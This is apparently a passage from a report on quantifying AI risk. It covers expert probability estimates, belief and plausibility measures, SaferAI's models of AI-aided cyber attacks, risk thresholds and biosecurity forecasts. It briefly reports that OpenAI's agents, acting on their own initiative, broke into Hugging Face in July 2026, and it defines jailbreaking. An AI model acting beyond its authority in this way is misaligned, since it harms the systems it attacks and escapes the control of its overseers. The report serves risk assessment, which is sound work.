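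The panels' experience supports much of this. Well-informed people debated for weeks, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 170. Estimates also vary with the definition of catastrophe and the choice of average.

The best reply is that governments can't avoid taking a position. Carlsmith notes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even if they never state a forecast. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were too low to justify the cost, and that view may be easier to challenge once someone has written it down. To decide whether to act, a government also only needs to know whether the probability is high enough to make the action worthwhile, not its exact value.

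Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output, and a safety rule would remove 1% of the risk. The rule is worth $1.2 billion at the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% and $200 billion at the concerned group's estimate of 20%. Both groups should support the rule if it costs less than $1.2 billion, and neither should if it costs more than $200 billion, so their disagreement affects the decision only when the cost is between those amounts.

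That range is wide, and many of the policies that governments debate fall within it. The other inputs are also uncertain. Nobody knows whether the rule would remove 1% of the risk or none of it. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might value the loss at a thousand times as much, and the skeptics' estimate would then justify spending over $1 trillion on a rule that might not work. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number this uncertain can't justify costly restrictions on its own. It can still justify cheap precautions, and they too favor measures that would help whether or not the danger is real, such as better defenses against cyber attacks.

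### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability is misleading because it mixes randomness with ignorance. He recommends two other measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

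As an example, Lohn asks how likely you are to roll a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

| Measure | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | One side certainly has a star | 1/6, or 17% |
| Plausibility | Four sides could have a star | 4/6, or 67% |
| Probability | One of the three sides you have seen has a star | 1/3, or 33% |

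In general, an expert can divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The three measures are then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

With no ignorance, all three are the same. With a lot of it, they can be far apart, and Lohn shows that people with very different probabilities may have the same belief. He applies this to the 250-fold gap between the skeptics and the concerned group:

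| Group | *C* | *N* | *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

On these numbers, the groups agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe. The skeptics think they have strong evidence against it, while the concerned group thinks almost nothing is known. Arguing about how an AI might take over would then waste their time, and they should instead discuss the skeptics' reasons for confidence.

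Nobody asked the groups these questions, so Lohn invented the divisions to show what is mathematically possible. He thinks their real beliefs probably differed, given their reasons. The table also depends on his formula for probability, which leaves out *I*. Another common rule divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. It would give the skeptics about 25% and the concerned group about 50%, reducing a 250-fold disagreement to a twofold one with no change in either group's beliefs.

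Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Whoever combines their estimates has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, and its plausibility is 100% because neither expert has any evidence against it.

If each expert assigns all the remaining weight to no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest to sum to 1, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

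The same two opening statements can therefore produce a belief from 3% to 32% and a plausibility from 4% to 100%. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and says that no rule is always best. The rules give similar results when both experts admit to a lot of ignorance. If an analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 7.8% and Yager's 7.6%. But both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which it isn't if they have read the same articles about AI. Lohn suggests a form of averaging for such cases, which gives 5.2%.

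Combining experts' estimates by Dempster's rule can give absurd results. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that the next AI disaster will be a cyber attack and 1% sure it will be an accident, while another is 99% sure it will be an epidemic and 1% sure it will be an accident. The rule gives an accident a probability of 100%, because it is the only outcome that both experts consider possible.

Lohn also admits that the new measures are as much an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" as probability is. They may be less accurate than probabilities, which forecasters have had more practice with. Testing this would require many catastrophes, and he hopes there will never be enough. His main aim is to communicate uncertainty better.

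Reporting belief and plausibility could help set priorities. Suppose threat E has a belief of 8% and a plausibility of 12%, while threat F has a belief of 1% and a plausibility of 90%. Lohn's formula gives both a probability of about 8% or 9%. E is well understood, so a team should work on safeguards. For F, the best use of the first few months may be to find out whether the danger is real. A single probability would not show this difference, although an organization with only one team would still have to choose between the two threats. Lohn recommends asking experts for a probability as before, then asking how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe, which takes little extra work.

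## Numbers attached to scenarios: AI-aided cyber attacks and epidemics

Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so he had no records to check his numbers against. Cyber attacks happen every day, which makes them one of the easier threats for estimating how much danger AI adds. In 2025 the research group SaferAI built numerical models of nine kinds of AI-aided cyber attack. Other researchers have made similar estimates for epidemics, for which there is much less evidence.

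### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's method. They treat risk as the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance of success, multiplied by the damage. The analysts work in six steps:

1. They choose scenarios. They sort attacks by attacker, target and type, then keep combinations that are realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI.
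2. They break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per successful attack.
3. They estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. They choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what an AI model can do.
5. They ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The increase over the baseline is the uplift.
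6. They combine the estimates by simulation.

An invented example shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$90 million** | **4.5 times** |

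No factor rises by more than 60%, but the damage rises to 4.5 times the baseline. An analyst who measured only the success rate would have expected damage of 1.6 times the baseline.

The experts give a range for each factor, not just a best guess. In each run of the simulation, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many runs, the analysts have a spread of possible damages. They can use it to estimate, for example, the probability that damage will exceed $100 million. A regulator could compare that probability with a limit.

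### Nine scenarios and one human panel

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two concern ransomware, one against small companies and one against large ones, and two concern sabotage of infrastructure. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. The best AI of late 2025 solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

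SaferAI put only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, to a panel of human experts. It approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and made a second round of estimates. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

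Some answers suggest that the experts found the estimates hard to make. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave one factor the same figure at every level of AI ability.

At that rate, doing all nine scenarios one after another would cost $90,000 and take well over a year. The cost is modest, but few people know both AI and cybersecurity well. Nuclear regulators have run much larger assessments. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions one that covered five American plants and used several hundred experts over several years.

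For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had an AI model play five security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the small-company scenario, which both panels estimated, the AI panel's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of numbers of attackers and amounts of money were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

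Lorenz and Fritz repeated the small-company exercise with two other AI models. For very capable AI, one model predicted more growth in the number of attackers and attempts than the humans did, while the other's predictions were closer to the humans'. The low estimates may therefore be specific to the model SaferAI used. Lorenz and Fritz also found that switching the underlying model changed the estimates about twice as much as switching the specialist it played, so five specialists played by one model should count as fewer than five separate opinions.

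Murray and colleagues estimated that late-2025 AI raised the risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They estimated that AI able to solve every benchmark task would raise it considerably more. The uplift from late-2025 AI was largest for phishing by amateurs, but AI did not generally help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single factor explained the uplift across scenarios.

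In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The AI panel thought the tools of the time would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall also seems to be arithmetic, because the panel gave narrower ranges than the baseline. For example, suppose an attack usually does $1 million of damage but has a 10% chance of doing $50 million, so the average is $5.9 million. If the panel then estimates the damage with AI at close to $2 million in every case, the usual damage has doubled but the average has fallen by two-thirds.

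Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the models can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. However, an AI panel that underestimates the number of attackers but not success rates will rank a scenario too low if its main effect is to attract more attackers.

### Which stage stops attackers

Breaking an attack into stages lets analysts ask where attackers most often fail. SaferAI gives each stage a share of the total difficulty. If *p*ₜ is the chance of passing stage *t* after passing the earlier ones, then:

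share of stage *t* = log *p*ₜ / (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Suppose an attack has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 80%. It succeeds 8% of the time, and the second stage accounts for 64% of the difficulty. If AI raises the second stage's success rate to 60%, the attack succeeds 24% of the time. The first stage then becomes the main obstacle, with 49% of the difficulty, although its success rate is still 50%.

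SaferAI found a shift of this kind in its small-company model. Without AI, gaining higher permissions on a computer was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other computers on the network, but with late-2025 AI it was a smaller one. Getting into the network was the second-largest obstacle in both cases. Once AI could solve every benchmark task, getting in became less of an obstacle relative to the two later stages.

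A company that expects attackers to have much better AI might therefore spend less of its budget on keeping them out and more on limiting what they can do once they are inside. SaferAI says only that defenders may prefer to strengthen either the stages where attackers already struggle or the ones where they don't.

When the success rates of the stages are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the success rate of the whole attack. In the example, cutting the first stage from 50% to 25% helps exactly as much as cutting the second from 60% to 30%. The company should choose the cheaper cut, but the model doesn't include costs. It can't rank defenses without an equivalent of the loss-averted column for threats A, B and C.

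The model is more directly useful to people who design tests. The experts' damage estimates rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. This may be because BountyBench is more realistic, which would be a reason to build more tests like it, or only because its tasks cover a wider range of difficulty.

### Asking about the parts or the total

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that multiplying so many factors gives a better estimate than asking experts directly. He suggested giving cybersecurity experts a detailed description of a new AI model and asking how much damage it would cause in a year. He welcomed explanations of their reasoning, but expected their totals to be more accurate than SaferAI's.

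Roger mainly argued that the model leaves out how people react. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defense and governments may intervene. Attackers may also run out of easy targets, and defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software first. An expert who estimates the total can at least roughly allow for all this.

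The reactions of attackers and defenders could change the estimate substantially. In the invented example, expected damage with AI was $90 million. It would rise to $180 million if higher profits doubled the number of attackers, or fall to $45 million if defenders cut the success rate to 4%. The estimate varies by a factor of four depending on which reaction is stronger, and a model with fixed factors includes neither.

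SaferAI's team replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed on them more readily. They pointed to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates, though they admitted these might not apply to their models. They also said that producing a total was only half of the model's purpose. The other half is to show where the risk comes from, so that people can decide which safeguards and tests to work on.

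Roger thought experts' agreement on narrow questions was a bad reason to prefer those questions. If experts agree about every factor but not about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine, and the organizers' choice of model hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks.

Lorenz and Fritz found an example that supports both sides. SaferAI stated in its worksheet that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000, then asked about the amount paid. On each AI panel, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, instead of the intended $550,000. Narrow questions can evidently be misread too, but the researchers could find this mistake by reading the reasons given for that one factor. Nobody would have noticed it in a single estimate of total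 damage. After the researchers reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

Roger is probably right about forecasting total damage, because the missing reactions are large and an expert can at least consider them. But a total alone is of little use for choosing between safeguards. Nobody has yet tried both methods on the same scenario. SaferAI would like to do so and use the totals to correct its model, but says it has lacked the time and money. An easy first step would be to ask the next panel for the total before showing them the factors. This would add only one estimate to the 50 that experts already make, and the fault-tree experiments support asking in that order.

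SaferAI concedes other weaknesses, including that it mostly treats the factors as independent. Suppose the estimate for each of the four factors in the example is typically double or half the true value. The total will typically be wrong by a factor of four if the errors are independent, but by a factor of 16 if they share a cause, such as a general overestimate of AI. Drawing all the values in each run from one expert reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The team knows of ways to model the connections between factors, but these would need still more estimates from the experts.

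SaferAI also holds defenses constant in its models, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. It assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards built into the AI. Most importantly, it has not yet compared its results with records of real attacks.

### Forecasts and records of cybercrime

Murray and colleagues point out that a numerical forecast is easy to check. If a model predicts that damage will grow tenfold and actual losses hardly change, its authors know they have to revise it. They could compare its predictions with the FBI's annual total of reported losses from cyber-enabled crime, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

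The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts of this total in its 2026 LEAP survey. The table gives the median expert's answers in billions of dollars. The last row shows losses if they kept growing at their average rate from 2022 to 2025, about 27% a year.

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress by 2030 | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 31 | 50 | 70 |
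| Recent growth continues | 27 | 43 | 87 |

The experts expected losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Yet even with rapid progress, where AI matches the best humans at nearly everything, the median expert expected the growth of cybercrime to slow enough that losses in 2031 would be below the recent trend. That could be right, since growth of 27% a year rarely lasts. But many panelists also expected AI-enabled deception to be a main cause of future losses, and they gave only a one in four chance that losses would reach $93 billion, which is not far above the trend.

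The FBI has not yet published its total for 2026. That total will be a weak test of these forecasts, because the two medians for 2026 are only $6 billion apart and the total includes a lot of fraud unrelated to AI. It will be an even weaker test of SaferAI's models, which cover nine narrow scenarios. If a scenario makes up 1% of all losses and its damage rises tenfold, the total goes up by only 9%.

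None of SaferAI's nine scenarios fits the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. They all begin with human attackers who misuse AI, whereas OpenAI's agents acted on their own initiative. The formula can't easily account for such an event, because the baseline number of such attackers is zero, and zero multiplied by any uplift is still zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new AI threats need a different approach.

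### Networks and fixed limits

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want numbers for another purpose, to decide when a risk has become intolerable. They reviewed the cyber thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and found that many rested on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to actual harm. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" rather than numbers, but the developer Magic's threshold included a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs.

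Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but each model follows one attack from beginning to end. Jackson and colleagues want to include wider influences, such as defenses, and to update the result as evidence comes in.

Suppose a government has decided to act if the chance of a severe cyber attack in the next year exceeds 20%. It thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers have obtained a powerful new AI model. If they have, there is a 60% chance that defenders have it as well. All the numbers are invented:

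| Who has the model | Chance of this situation | Chance of a severe attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 5% |
| Attackers only | 20% | 40% |
| Attackers and defenders | 30% | 15% |

The overall chance of a severe attack is 15%, so the government waits. If it learns that attackers have the model, the chance rises to 25% and the government should act. If it then learns that defenders have the model too, the chance falls back to 15%. The network also shows that getting the model to defenders quickly would be very valuable, which a threshold based only on the model's abilities would not show.

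This answers part of Roger's objection, because defenses are now in the model. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other. It can also become unmanageable, because a variable that depends on three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

Touzet and colleagues suggest managing AI risks with fixed guarantees against certain unacceptable events and probability estimates for the rest. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine the two in this way. In one arrangement they describe for AI, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

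A fixed limit removes a threat from the ranking, since the developer must guard against it whatever its estimated probability. This is attractive for severe threats whose probability estimates nobody trusts. But engineers can guarantee very little about current AI systems, because their inner workings come from training rather than design by hand. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI that can be proved safe. Meanwhile, a limit on what an AI system may be connected to is easier to enforce than a limit on how it behaves.

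At the workshop on AI risk modeling, Jackson and colleagues compared SaferAI's approach with the network approach. Participants expected the field to need several models, because one good enough for choosing between safeguards may not be good enough for declaring AI safe. They also doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when data were poor, since it can make weak guesses look precise.

They had no good way to validate models of catastrophes that have not happened. They suggested checking parts of a model, for example with trials that measure how much AI helps beginners with a particular task. Researchers have now run such a trial in biology, and forecasters had predicted the result.

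### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

The epidemic forecasts came from direct questions, much as Roger recommends. In the study described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI had reached certain abilities. These are the median expert's answers:

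| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, gives the 1.5% figure for several other abilities. The safeguards were measures by AI companies against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

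These answers come closer than most estimates of AI risk to showing how much loss safeguards would avert. A 1.25% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to 1,250 expected deaths a year. The safeguards would reduce that to 400, averting 850 expected deaths, or more if the epidemic is larger. A funder could compare that with the cost of the safeguards. But the experts judged the safeguards as a package, so the figure doesn't show which one to fund first.

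The numbers are also less precise than they look. The median risk estimate was slightly lower for AI that helps half of all non-experts make a virus than for AI that does well on a test, though one would expect the first to be at least as dangerous.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched them by April 2025. AI had probably gained another of the listed abilities too. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already five times the baseline.

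Later forecasters disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists that began after o3's result. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests a problem with estimates that depend on a single ability. Experts who thought the test result was years away may have assumed that AI would be more useful in every way by then, but the result came early, without those other improvements.

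### What AI did for beginners in the laboratory

The survey accompanied a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some of them with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were known, the forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

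| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' prediction | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew the work best, did worst. Each group had so few forecasters that this ranking may not hold in other trials.

The result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The percentages correspond to about five successful people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. An analysis of all the tasks, not just the core three, estimated the AI group's success at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely for novices using the AI of that time.

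Most of the forecasters barely changed their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. For 2026, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed. An organization could use answers like these to decide in advance which trial result would justify moving people to biosecurity.

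In the two biology studies, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a difficult test and overestimated how much AI would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. SaferAI's fifth step also depends on converting a benchmark score into an estimate of real-world success, and no trial has tested that conversion for most of the factors in its models. The two errors in biology partly canceled out, but there is no reason to expect that in general.

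The trial also does not show how much AI helps people with more skill. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise when they used its model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. Experienced biologists need less help than novices to succeed, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps them.
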